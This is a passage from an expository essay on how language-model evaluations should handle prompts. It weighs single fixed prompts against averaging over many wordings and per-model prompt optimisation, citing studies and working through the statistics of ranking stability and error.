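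Asking more questions would reduce the noise but not the interaction, because every question would still use the same format. Averaging over several prompts does reduce the interaction, which is the main argument for testing with many wordings.

A supporter can reply that the interaction is not an error if the score is only meant to describe performance with this prompt. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, call a feature of the test a protocol if the reported result names it, as "zero-shot accuracy" does, and they analyse each version separately. They average over features that the result does not name, including the wording of instructions. By this standard, "40% on SimpleQA with this exact prompt" is a well-defined result. The interaction becomes an error when someone leaves out the prompt and reads the score as a measure of what the model knows.

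### How large the interaction can be

GPT-NeoX-20B, an early open base model, is an extreme case. On ARC-Easy, a simpler set of science questions, it scored 72.4% in the cloze format and 26.5% in the lettered one, where guessing would give about 25%. Biderman and colleagues examined its output and found that it was failing to follow the lettered format. They point out that if this format had been the standard at the time, researchers might have decided that the model's training data was worthless. Giving every model the same prompt would not have prevented that mistake.

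This example is dated, and it depends on lettered options, which an open-ended test does not have. It shows how bad a mismatch between model and format can be, but gives little evidence of how common such mismatches are today.

Gu and colleagues deal with this mismatch by running every model in both formats and keeping the better score. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 70B scores 93.7% with lettered options and 69.0% without them, while Falcon 7B scores 27.2% with them and 49.7% without. Keeping the better score gives up strict uniformity to remove a large interaction between model and format, and is a small step towards finding the best prompt for each model. But Gu and colleagues make no allowance for models that can handle only one kind of answer label, because they want to encourage models that respond sensibly to any reasonable input.

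They also checked whether lighter edits would have changed their results. With five models on three benchmarks, they changed some punctuation and labels, replaced three of the five examples, or did both. No score moved by more than 2.8 points, or by more than 1.8 when only the wording changed. On two benchmarks, the models ranked in the same order under every variant. On ARC-Easy, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B swapped places under two of the three variants, but they had been only 0.3 points apart. This supports using one fixed prompt, at least when the alternatives are close variants and the examples already show the model what to do.

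Li and Ni found much larger effects when they added examples. On ARC-Easy, with scores averaged over 16 combinations of wording and option order, Llama 3.2 3B led Qwen2 1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt had no examples but trailed it by 16.6 when the prompt had two. They found 16 such reversals among 270 pairs of models on four benchmarks, and most involved this Llama model. On ARC, its drop disappeared when they presented the examples as earlier turns in a chat. Large interactions may therefore come mostly from mismatches between particular models and formats. This favours short prompts, because leaving out examples removes the risk of formatting them in a way that lowers a model's score.

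Even a short instruction about format can lower a model's score if the model doesn't follow it. On the four-option science questions of GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives no points for an answer that isn't in the required format. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from guessing, and Epoch AI attributes this to the model's poor formatting.

### Whether a short prompt is neutral

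Biderman and colleagues describe evaluations as advertisements and say developers are under pressure to pick flattering tests and prompts. A developer can try dozens of long prompts on its own model and report only the best score. A prompt with just "Answer the question:" and the question leaves much less to adjust.

But once a prompt is fixed and public, developers can tune the model to fit it. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to match the exact format of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, including the characters that separate parts of the prompt. A plain question is less open to this kind of gaming. Training a model to do better on plain questions would probably also help its users, unlike training it to expect a particular separator.

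The order of priorities in lm-eval carries a related risk, because it gives top priority to the procedure preferred by people whose own models are being tested. That procedure becomes the default only if they widely agree on it, so no single company can choose it. But they could still agree on methods that make newer models in general look better than they are.

A short prompt can also affect models unequally. *HalluScore* asked for brief answers to reduce verbosity and discourage speculation. But Le Jeune and colleagues found that such a request had a clear effect on only some of the models they tested. Prompt and model may therefore interact, with the same request lowering one model's accuracy and leaving another's unchanged.

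OpenAI's claim that simple prompts are more realistic is plausible, but its notes give no data for it. Biderman and colleagues also want more realistic tests, and observe that popular knowledge benchmarks look more like exam papers than ordinary use. By that standard, a SimpleQA question on its own is fairly realistic, and "Solve the following multiple choice problem" is less so. A plain prompt may be close to what many people type, but it can't represent all the ways they phrase the same question, add context and make typing errors.

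The argument that a single prompt saves computing is easier to accept. Running four versions of every test takes four times as much computing. When Gu and colleagues checked, averaging the four versions changed a model's score by at most 1.4 points compared with the standard prompt, and they decided that this did not justify the extra computing.

### When a minimal prompt says too little

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from prompts that did not specify the task. They compared ten "minimal" prompts with ten "instruction" prompts on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, sorting news by topic, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models.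 The table gives some of the average accuracies, with the standard deviation across the ten prompts in brackets. These results come from comparing the probabilities of the possible labels.

| Model and task | Minimal | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base, MMLU | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B tuned, MMLU | 51.2% (20.7) | 68.9% (0.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B base, film reviews | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
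| Llama 3.2 3B base, film reviews | 82.6% (5.1) | 77.6% (11.9) |
| Llama 2 13B base, news topics | 60.5% (7.6) | 49.4% (3.8) |

On MMLU, clear instructions almost eliminated the differences between prompts. The last two rows show that instructions do not always help. All three base models did worse with them on the news task, and Pecher and colleagues suspect problems with the dataset and the models. Adding two examples per label gave the most consistent improvement, which weakens the case for dropping examples entirely. But the models are fairly small and some are old, so the result may not apply to current ones.

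Pecher and colleagues use "minimal" for barer prompts than those of OpenAI or Epoch AI. One is a film review followed by "My feedback to the film is". The model could reasonably continue with "fantastic", but the scoring uses the labels "positive" and "negative", and neither is given in the prompt. With prompts like this, the model often gave the labels probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, so the tester was comparing words the model would hardly ever write. When the base version of Llama 3.1 answered freely, it scored 4.1% on the reviews with minimal prompts and 72.7% with instructions.

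One comparison suggests that a bare prompt is enough when the input itself makes clear what kind of answer to give. Pecher and colleagues also gave the tuned Llama 3.1 the minimal prompts in its chat format, which marks the text as a message from a user. The accuracy of its written answers on MMLU rose from 39.2% to 68.6%, and the standard deviation fell from 16.5 to 1.8. On film reviews, the same change raised accuracy only from 14.2% to 25.6%. The gains probably differ because an exam question comes with its answer options, while a film review doesn't indicate what kind of answer is expected.

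A minimal prompt is underspecified when two equally reasonable responses to it would get different marks. A SimpleQA question specifies the fact required, but not whether the model should guess when it is unsure. When Epoch AI sent the questions alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined most of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly any. Both responses are reasonable, but a score based on the share of correct answers penalises the model that declines more often. Epoch AI's added instruction to guess removes the ambiguity, and the prompt is still short. A minimal prompt needs to include any information about the marking that affects how the model should answer.

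### Testing a prompt before adopting it

Before evaluators settle on a short prompt, they can check whether it puts some models at a disadvantage. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) did this in *LEVANTE-bench*, which compares children with vision-language models (models that take images as well as text). They tried eight prompts on five small models across six multiple-choice tasks, for 240 combinations in all. The tasks included vocabulary, maths and matrix reasoning (completing a visual pattern). The prompts combined four ways of framing the task with two answer formats, a single letter or a short JSON record.

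For each task they looked for the prompt whose worst score across the models was highest:

chosen prompt = the *p* that maximises [the minimum over *m* of accuracy(*m*, *p*)]

The minimal framing with a JSON answer did best on four of the six tasks, and the main study used it. Richer prompts had very uneven effects. A system message calling the model an expert raised InternVL 8B's matrix-reasoning score by 12.7 points but lowered the smaller InternVL 2B's by 20.3. Asking the smallest models to reason step by step reduced their vocabulary scores by 23.5 points, because they reached the length limit before giving a usable answer. In maths, though, the same instruction raised Qwen 0.8B's score from 29.6% to 57.0%, so the short prompt had considerably understated that model's ability.

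Choosing the prompt with the highest minimum score across models protects the weakest model, but stronger models' scores have little effect on the choice. Suppose a weak and a strong model score 30% and 80% with one prompt, and 31% and 60% with another. This rule selects the second prompt, which raises the weak model's score by one point and lowers the strong model's by 20. An evaluator could instead measure how far each model falls below its own best score and choose the prompt with the smallest maximum shortfall, which here is the first.

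The models in LEVANTE-bench's 240 combinations had at most four billion parameters, while the main study included much larger ones. Tan and colleagues found that richer prompts often helped models with four billion parameters or more, so their minimal prompt may understate what the larger models can do. They also had to change the prompt for SmolVLM 2, which could not produce JSON reliably, and asked it for a single letter instead.

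### Scores with unknown prompts

A fixed prompt helps a comparison only if every model receives it. OpenAI's results table in simple-evals lists the system message as "unknown" for all ten models from other developers, because OpenAI took those results from elsewhere. On MATH, a set of maths problems, the table gives 76.6% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and 76.1% for Grok 2. Because Grok 2's prompt is unknown, the prompt effect does not cancel out, and the half-point difference doesn't show which model is better. SimpleQA is probably an exception, since the 28.9% listed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet matches the figure that Wei and colleagues measured themselves.

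Unknown settings may account for much larger gaps. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take three points. Epoch AI believes the settings differed but says the exact cause is hard to find because testers often do not publish their prompts and temperatures. OpenAI stopped adding new models and results to simple-evals in July 2025, but it still hosts the code for SimpleQA, so other testers can run that benchmark on any model with the same prompt.

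## The case for testing with many wordings

When models are compared on a single shared prompt, the result depends partly on how well that prompt suits each model. Averaging over several prompts reduces this model-prompt interaction. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that a score from a single instruction is very weak evidence of how well a model performs, or even of which of two models is better. They recommend reporting results across a set of paraphrases.

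### Rankings that depend on the instruction

Mizrahi and colleagues took 39 tasks from three benchmarks and changed only the instructions, not the items. One benchmark, LMENTRY, has simple language tasks, such as writing a word that does not contain a given letter. The other two, BIG-bench Hard and BIG-bench Lite, are selections from a large collection of more varied tasks.

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the paraphrases for LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard, either by rewording the original instruction or by describing the task and then writing new instructions from the description. An annotator read every paraphrase and discarded 10% for LMENTRY and about 16% for BIG-bench Hard, which left roughly 240 and 175 per task. For BIG-bench Lite, the researchers used seven to twelve instructions per task that other people had written by hand. The study covered about 6.5 million test instances and 20 models, of which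 16 were open and four were OpenAI models that were run in a smaller test.

To see whether different instructions ranked the models alike, Mizrahi and colleagues used a statistic called Kendall's W. If *m* instructions each rank *n* models, *R*ᵢ is the sum of the ranks model *i* receives, and *R̄* is the average of those sums:

W = 12 Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

W is 1 when the models rank in the same order under every instruction. For example, if three models rank identically under two instructions, their rank sums are 2, 4 and 6. If the two orders are opposite, every sum is 4 and W is 0.

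On the LMENTRY tasks W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54, and on BIG-bench Hard from 0.63 to 0.87. The handwritten instructions for BIG-bench Lite gave values from 0.32 to 0.91, so the disagreement isn't limited to machine-written text. On one BIG-bench Hard task, T0pp ranked first of eleven models under one instruction and ninth under another. Very small edits could also affect related models in opposite ways. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in LMENTRY instructions lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised Flan-T5-XL's by 46, so a fixed prompt with either word would have favoured one of them.

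These models are now outdated, and the most striking examples are extreme cases. Mizrahi and colleagues illustrate the changes in ranking with the pair of instructions that agreed least, out of the more than 15,000 pairs that 175 instructions can form. Each score also came from at most 100 items. With 100 items and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is five points, so the ranking of models with similar ability could change by chance. Some of the disagreement may also come from the scoring, since the BIG-bench tasks required an exact match with the expected text.

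For *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger set of results, all from multiple-choice tests. They varied five features of the prompt: the wording of the instruction (13 versions), the labels on the options (6), the separator between options (7), the order of the options (6), and whether the prompt included examples (2). The combinations give 6,552 versions of each question. With 7,800 questions and five small open models, the dataset has more than 250 million answers, which other researchers can use to test methods without running the models again.

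On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, OLMo's accuracy ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. Much of that range probably comes from the order of the options. One of the orders in DOVE always puts the correct option first, which would give a near-perfect score to a model that tends to pick the first option. Wording alone had a smaller effect. Averaged over the other four features, Mistral 7B's accuracy differed by 8 points between the best and worst instruction.

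### What to report instead of one score

Mizrahi and colleagues think the right summary depends on who will use it. Someone building a product around one fixed instruction should look at the *best* score a model reaches with any of the instructions. Developers presenting a new model should report the *average* over instructions. For a chatbot that has to handle many tasks, they propose a combined score that rewards a high best score and penalises a large drop from best to average:

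combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

On LMENTRY's rhyming task, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Instruct tied for the highest best score, at 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 across wordings. Its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43, or 0.32, where 0.43 is 1 minus the gap between its best and average scores. A steadier model with a best score of 0.60 and an average of 0.55 would get 0.57.

The best score across wordings tends to be too high because it is the highest of many noisy scores. Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the winning instruction on new items. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt frequently changed from one evaluation to the next, especially when each prompt was tested on few items. The average score across wordings is a safer summary for comparing models in general.

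Another option is to publish the whole range. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built FormatSpread to find that range without running every layout on every question. It works as follows:

1. The tester lists plausible choices for each part of a layout: the separator after a field name such as "Passage", the spacing between fields, the capitals, and the style of numbering. A set of rules combines these into layouts with the same meaning.
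2. The program draws a random sample of layouts, for example 320.
3. It gives each layout a probability curve (a Beta distribution) that represents what is known so far about its accuracy. The curve is wide at first and narrows as results come in.
4. It draws one random value from each curve, tests the layout with the highest value on a small batch of questions, and updates that layout's curve. It repeats this until half the budget is gone. This method, called Thompson sampling, concentrates the questions on layouts that may turn out to be the best.
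5. It spends the other half of the budget looking for the worst layout in the same way.
6. It reports the lowest and highest accuracy, and the difference between them, which is the spread.

With 320 layouts and a limit of 51,200 answers, this method estimated the spread to within one point of its true value, while dividing the questions evenly among the layouts was off by four points.

The spread in scores between prompt layouts reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, but that was an extreme. When Sclar and colleagues sampled ten layouts, the median spread across models and tasks was 7.5 points. They also found that when either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that another layout would reverse the result by at least as much.

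Sclar and colleagues ran their main experiments on classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five examples in every prompt, and varied only the layout. The results therefore show little about rewording an open-ended question. Sclar and colleagues also accept that a single layout is enough for many purposes, such as building a system that will always use that layout.

### The worst wording of each question

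A model that serves millions of people will receive some badly chosen wordings, and an average score can hide how well it handles them. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes reporting the worst result. The test uses free-form answers to a varied set of user requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and revised them. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each of the tested model's answers with its own answer and estimated how likely the tested model's was to be better, so a score of 50 means it judged the two equally good. For each request, Cao and colleagues took the lowest of the eleven scores (one for the original wording and ten for the paraphrases), then averaged these lowest scores over all requests.

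| Model | Original | Worst | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B chat | 32.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 | 29.2 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 29.6 | 8.7 | 62.4 | 31.0 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 25.6 | 5.4 | 43.5 | 19.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.5 | 5.4 | 39.9 | 20.0 |

With the original wording, Llama 2 7B led GPT-3.5 Turbo by eight points, but averaged over the wordings it was slightly behind. Testers could not have avoided this by removing a few bad wordings, because hardly any wording was the worst for all seven models. Cao and colleagues also showed four of the models two wordings and asked which would lead to a better answer, and the models did little better than guessing.

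Like the range, the worst score depends on how many wordings the tester tries, so it is hard to compare between studies. For Llama 2 70B, it was 14.0 with five wordings and 9.4 with eleven, and it was still falling. Chance also affects the worst score. If a model has a 50% chance of giving a good answer however the request is worded, the worst of eleven answers will be good only once in 2,048 requests, and the best will be bad just as rarely. The gap between the best and worst scores would be close to 100 points even though wording had no effect. Here too, only repeated runs with an unchanged prompt can separate chance from wording.

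### How many prompts a comparison needs

The average is less affected by extremes, and its error is easy to calculate. In the additive model of scores, suppose the interaction between a model and a prompt has a standard deviation of 2 points for each model. When two models share one prompt, the error that the interaction adds to the gap between them is:

√(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points

If the tester samples *K* prompts independently and averages the results, the error falls with the square root of *K*:

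error = 2.8 / √*K*

Using four prompts reduces this error to 1.4 points, and using twelve reduces it to 0.8. Suppose one model is really 3 points better than the other. If interactions follow a bell curve and there are no other sources of error, a comparison with one prompt would put the wrong model ahead about 14% of the time. With twelve prompts, this would happen about once in 8,000 comparisons.

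The choice of questions also adds error. If both models get about 40% of 1,000 questions right, each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. The difference between the scores has a standard error of 2.2 points if the models' mistakes are unrelated.

| Test | Error from interaction | Error from questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1,000 questions | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 1 prompt, 10,000 questions | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
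| 12 prompts, 1,000 questions | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

In the last row, each question is asked once, with one of the twelve prompts, so the test requires no more answers from the model than the one in the first row. It is still more accurate than a test with ten times as many questions and one prompt. In practice, models tend to miss many of the same questions, which makes the error from questions smaller and the interaction a larger part of the total.

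All of this depends on the assumed standard deviation of 2 points. Reducing the error from interaction to 1 point takes 8 prompts if the standard deviation is 2 points, 50 if it is 5, and only one if it is half a point. A small pilot with several prompts and models can give a rough estimate of the standard deviation. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) describes a formal method by Lior and colleagues (2025) for deriving the number of runs a reliable evaluation needs.

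The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, but twelve rewordings of the same seed instruction may all suit the same model. If their interactions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging all twelve cuts the error only from 2.8 to 2.1 points, and adding more rewordings cannot bring it below 2.

### Cost, and ways to reduce it

The obvious objection to testing with many wordings is the cost. Producing DOVE took about 5,000 hours on graphics processors, which Habba and colleagues valued at more than $25,000, even though the models tested had at most eight billion parameters. Mizrahi and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of their main experiment partly because running the full experiment on GPT-4 would have cost thousands of dollars.

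A tester who only wants the average score across wordings doesn't need to run every prompt on every question. For the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues gave each item a randomly chosen paraphrase and scored the whole set, then repeated this 20 times. Even a single pass gives an unbiased estimate of the average, with no more model calls than an ordinary test. When models are compared, each question should have the same wording for every model, so that the general effect of the wording cancels out.

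Estimating how scores are spread over the prompts takes more work. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed a method called PromptEval for this. Picture a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question. An ordinary test fills in one row. PromptEval fills in a small number of cells scattered over the whole grid and estimates the rest:

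1. It picks a template that has had the fewest questions so far, then a question that has had the fewest templates. It repeats this until the budget runs out, so every row and column has about the same number of results.
2. The model answers the chosen questions with the chosen templates, and the tester marks the answers.
3. PromptEval finds the values of θ and β that best fit these marks, where θᵢ stands for how much template *i* helps and βⱼ for how hard question *j* is:

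 P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

4. For each template, it combines the real marks with the predicted probabilities for the questions that template was not tested on. This gives an estimated score for every template.
5. It sorts the estimated scores and reads off the median and other points, such as the score that only 5% of templates fall below.

For example, a template with θ = 0.5 has a 73% chance of a right answer on an easy question with β = −0.5, and a 27% chance on a hard one with β = 1.5. The formula comes from educational testing, where θ is a student's ability. More elaborate versions of PromptEval calculate θ from the template's text, so results for one template also inform the estimates for similar ones. The tester fits the formula separately for each language model, so the same template can have a high θ for one model and a low θ for another.

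Testing 100 templates on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions takes about 1.4 million answers. PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores across templates from about 2% of those answers, the equivalent of two ordinary runs. The median took the fewest answers to estimate, while the scores of the very best and worst templates were harder to estimate, so PromptEval is better suited to reporting typical performance than to finding the worst case.

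The MMLU results also give some support to using a single prompt. Over the whole exam, scores varied fairly little between templates, and Llama 3 70B Instruct ranked first of 15 models with every template. Within a single subject, though, the gap between a model's best and worst template was typically around 10 points. Templates that help in one subject may hurt in another, so the effects partly cancel over 57 subjects. Using several wordings is therefore more useful for a narrow test than for a broad one.

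Testers can also apply PromptEval to graders. Maia Polo and colleagues gave a model grader 100 different instructions for judging the same kind of free-form answers from four models of similar ability. The ranking of the four changed under 36% of the instructions. A tester who varies the wording of the questions but keeps one grading prompt may still get a ranking that depends on that prompt.

### Free-form answers in 2026

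The best evidence on short factual answers comes from the validated paraphrases of Faghih and colleagues, and it weakens the claim that one wording gives unreliable rankings. On SimpleQA, ranking their 13 models by average score across the wordings instead of by score on the original wording swaps only two pairs of neighbouring models. The models in each pair had been less than one point apart, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.99. On TruthfulQA, only one pair swaps. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the original wording remains a sound basis for comparing models overall.

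Faghih and colleagues got different results from Mizrahi and colleagues partly because the two groups reworded different things. Faghih and colleagues paraphrased each question separately, so a model's gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instruction that accompanies every item in a task. An instruction that confuses a model can lower its score on all the items at once, and adding more items will not correct this. Relying on a single wording is therefore less risky for testers who send SimpleQA questions with little or no added text than for those whose template includes a long instruction.

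The choice of prompt can change model rankings even when every model gets the same one. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores free-form output for structural novelty, compared the rankings from its standard prompt and five handwritten alternatives. Across all 15 pairs of wordings, the rank correlations ran from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. One model scored 5.16 with the standard prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the alternatives. But a request for something inventive leaves more room for interpretation than a request for a name or date. The researchers avoided words such as "extraterrestrial" that would explicitly ask for something unusual, though the wordings may still have suggested different amounts of novelty.

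### Which wordings make a fair sample

An average over prompts is only as meaningful as the set of prompts it covers. Maia Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose that set. A developer who can choose freely can pick paraphrases that raise its own model's score, just as it could pick a single favorable prompt. Publishing the paraphrases and the rule that produced them makes this easier to detect, though it doesn't show that the rule was good.

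Averaging over many wordings may also include instructions that no careful tester would use. In Mizrahi and colleagues' test of OpenAI models, the benchmark's original instruction beat the estimated average of the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For davinci, the oldest model, its average lead was 21 points. The original instructions may have been clearer, or the models may have seen them in training. If they were clearer, a supporter of fixed prompts can fairly argue that the average measures tolerance of clumsy instructions. That tolerance matters for a product whose users write their own prompts, but much less for one where an engineer writes the instruction once.

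Outright mistakes in the paraphrases seem to matter less for rankings. Mizrahi and colleagues compared their rankings before and after the annotator removed faulty paraphrases, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orders are identical. After they excluded one task whose official scoring program appeared to contain an error, τ averaged at least 0.95 for the best, average and combined scores. They conclude that testers can skip the manual check. This seems reasonable for averages over 200 instructions, where one faulty paraphrase has little weight, but a single faulty paraphrase can determine the worst score over eleven wordings.

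The kind of paraphrase may also matter. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports tests of five chat models on 120 tasks, with prompts altered in vocabulary, sentence structure or word forms. Particular kinds of change showed potential to improve on the models' original performance. A set of mostly synonym swaps could therefore give a different average from one that rearranges sentences. A tester can reduce this risk by including a fixed share of each kind.

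Paraphrases written by a model may not resemble what people type. Faghih and colleagues argue that their clean paraphrases give a lower limit on the instability users will see, because real queries are messier and more varied. This is plausible for queries with typing errors or missing context. But they also rejected any paraphrase that shared at least 80% of its words with the original. Many people may ask a simple factual question in almost the same words, so leaving out those near-copies could make models look less stable than users find them. The handwritten instructions for BIG-bench Lite don't show how users word questions either, since researchers wrote them for a benchmark. A better test would collect wordings from people who have been told what to find out but have not seen the original question.

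## The case for finding the best prompt for each model

An average over many wordings includes prompts that confuse the model, so it is a poor measure of what the model can do with a good prompt. Some evaluators therefore use elicitation, in which they keep revising each model's prompt and settings in response to the results. This goes further than picking the best score from a fixed list of instructions.

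The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that testers always mark every model's answers by the same criteria. But how strictly they standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

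A shared prompt can also distort a comparison. If a plain instruction like those in OpenAI's simple-evals leaves one model ten points below its best score and another only two points below, the prompt alone shifts the gap between them by eight points in the second model's favor.

### When the question is whether an ability exists

A success that luck can't explain shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails with one prompt may still succeed with another. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities. If a model fails a test of hacking skills because it refused or misread the task, the tester may conclude that it lacks those skills, and someone with a better prompt may later find that it has them.

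UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives this risk as a main reason for elicitation. Its methods include prompts that break a task into parts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise each other. It cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would. That figure covers elicitation in general, so it doesn't show how much wording alone can achieve. UK AISI also reports that raising the limit on an agent's compute changes its measured capability.

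The right amount of elicitation depends on which users the tester is worried about. UK AISI notes that malicious users differ in expertise, computing power and skill at writing prompts. The Network likewise advises that elicitation need only reach the level relevant to the question, not a model's upper limit. Even a long search can't prove that an ability is absent, because an untried prompt might have worked. UK AISI also admits that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a search that succeeded on one model may miss the same ability in another.

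The argument also applies to useful abilities. A company that will tune its prompt for whichever model it buys needs to know how the models compare after tuning. Sadjoli (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, recommends optimising the prompt for each model before choosing which model to use for a task.

### How much a badly matched prompt can cost

Claude 2.1, which Anthropic released in 2023, could take in around 500 pages of text at once. In one test, the tester put an out-of-place sentence in a long document and asked the model about it. In a legal text, for instance, the sentence declared November 21 "National Needle Hunting Day", and the model did not confirm the holiday. When Anthropic began the model's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", the score rose from 27% to 98%, by the company's own figures. Willison (2023), in *Long context prompting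 for Claude 2.1*, and The Decoder, in *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs*, both reported these figures.

Anthropic attributed the low score to training that had made the model reluctant to answer when a document offered little support. If so, the score mostly reflected caution rather than an inability to find the sentence. But the added words also change the task by implying that the document contains something relevant. They might make the model more likely to answer when the document has no answer, and a test with only answerable questions would not reveal this. A large gain for one model also doesn't show that models need different prompts. The Decoder noted that GPT-4 Turbo had similar trouble with long documents and that nobody yet knew whether the same words would help it.

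*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) offers more direct evidence on that point. It tested 61 prompts on ten models that take images as well as text, using three multiple-choice benchmarks. For most of the open models, the simplest prompt scored higher than the average across prompts, calculated without the highest and lowest tenth of scores. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, it usually scored lower than the average. On MMMU-Pro, which has questions with images in 30 subjects, the open model InternVL2.5-38B led GPT-4o by 5.8 points with the simplest prompt (59.3% to 53.5%) but by only 0.1 points on average (57.9% to 57.8%).

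Ismithdeen and colleagues think GPT-4o and Gemini gain more from elaborate prompts because they follow instructions better. The averages show that a short prompt can suit some models better than others. They don't show how well GPT-4o or Gemini would do with a prompt tuned for it, because some of the 61 prompts were deliberately bad, including one with instructions to act as a careless student.

*Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026), a study at PayPal, reports the most extreme figures. Models read about a planned product or policy change and chose one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. An answer was correct if it matched what had happened in the real case. Three versions of the open model Qwen3 scored between 54.5% and 72.7% with the prompt from PayPal's application. With a generic prompt, the same models did far worse on the same cases, and one dropped from 72.7%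 to 0%.

The test had only 11 cases, so the scores of 54.5% and 72.7% represent six and eight correct answers. The collapse was also largely due to output format. With the generic prompt, the models proposed actions outside the five allowed, such as "rollback", and the scoring program marked these wrong. The model that fell to zero had been fine-tuned in a way that tied its output format closely to the application's prompt. This is a real mismatch between model and prompt, but it is weak evidence of how well the model judges a product change.

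Khedar and colleagues' larger experiment, with 50 cases, is more informative. They added the same text to every model's prompt to define the five actions and discourage hedged answers.

| Model | Application's prompt | With definitions added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned | 62% | 78% |

The fine-tuned Qwen3 was significantly ahead of all three commercial models when the prompt lacked the definitions. After they were added, it did not differ significantly from any of the three, although a test with 50 cases could easily miss a real difference. Since every model received the same definitions, this supports using a clearer shared prompt. The original prompt had left out information about the marking, much like the film-review prompts that never mentioned the labels.

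### How prompt optimisation works

Searching by hand is slow, and the result depends on the skill of the person doing it. Prompt optimisation hands the job to a program that proposes prompts, scores them and keeps the best. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, used two such programs from DSPy, a toolkit that treats the instruction and the examples as replaceable parts of a prompt. The simpler one is called Bootstrap Few-Shot with Random Search:

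1. The model answers a set of training questions using the benchmark's usual instruction.
2. The program keeps the questions that the model answered well, together with its answers, as possible examples.
3. It draws up to three of these examples at random, adds them to the prompt, and scores the new prompt on a separate set of validation questions.
4. After 16 such trials, it returns the prompt with the highest score.

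The other program, MIPROv2, also rewrites the instruction. A language model proposes instructions based on a summary of the data, some examples and the results of earlier trials. A statistical model then predicts which combinations of instruction and examples are worth trying. Aali and colleagues allowed it 13 trials. With either program, each model can end up with a different prompt, because the search depends on that model's answers. The most expensive search cost less than $10.

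The tester must then score the winning prompt on questions that played no part in the search. Otherwise the result will include some luck. Suppose 16 prompts are equally good, with a true accuracy of 50%, and the tester tries each on 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of five points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 16 scores will on average be about 1.77 standard errors too high:

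50 + 1.77 × 5 ≈ 59%

The search has found no better prompt, but the "tuned" score looks nine points higher. In practice, the inflation is smaller because different prompts tend to fail on the same questions. Testing on new questions removes the inflation. It also stops the model from copying answers from the examples in an optimised prompt, which it can do if the same questions appear in the test.

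The Network's guidance calls tuning and scoring on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests setting aside two to five questions for trying things out by hand, then using 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. Scoring on fewer questions makes the result less precise. On SimpleQA Verified, which has 1,000 questions, keeping 250 for scoring would raise the standard error of a 40% score from about 1.5 points to 3.1. A larger benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. The original SimpleQA, with over 4,000 questions, could set aside several hundred for tuning with little loss of precision.

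### What optimisation changed on HELM

Aali and colleagues applied their optimisers to HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford framework whose public rankings typically use the same prompt for every model. They tested six models on seven benchmarks, ranging from school maths to medical exams, with five kinds of prompt: HELM's own, the same instruction in DSPy's layout, the same layout with an added request to reason step by step, and the output of each of the two optimisers.

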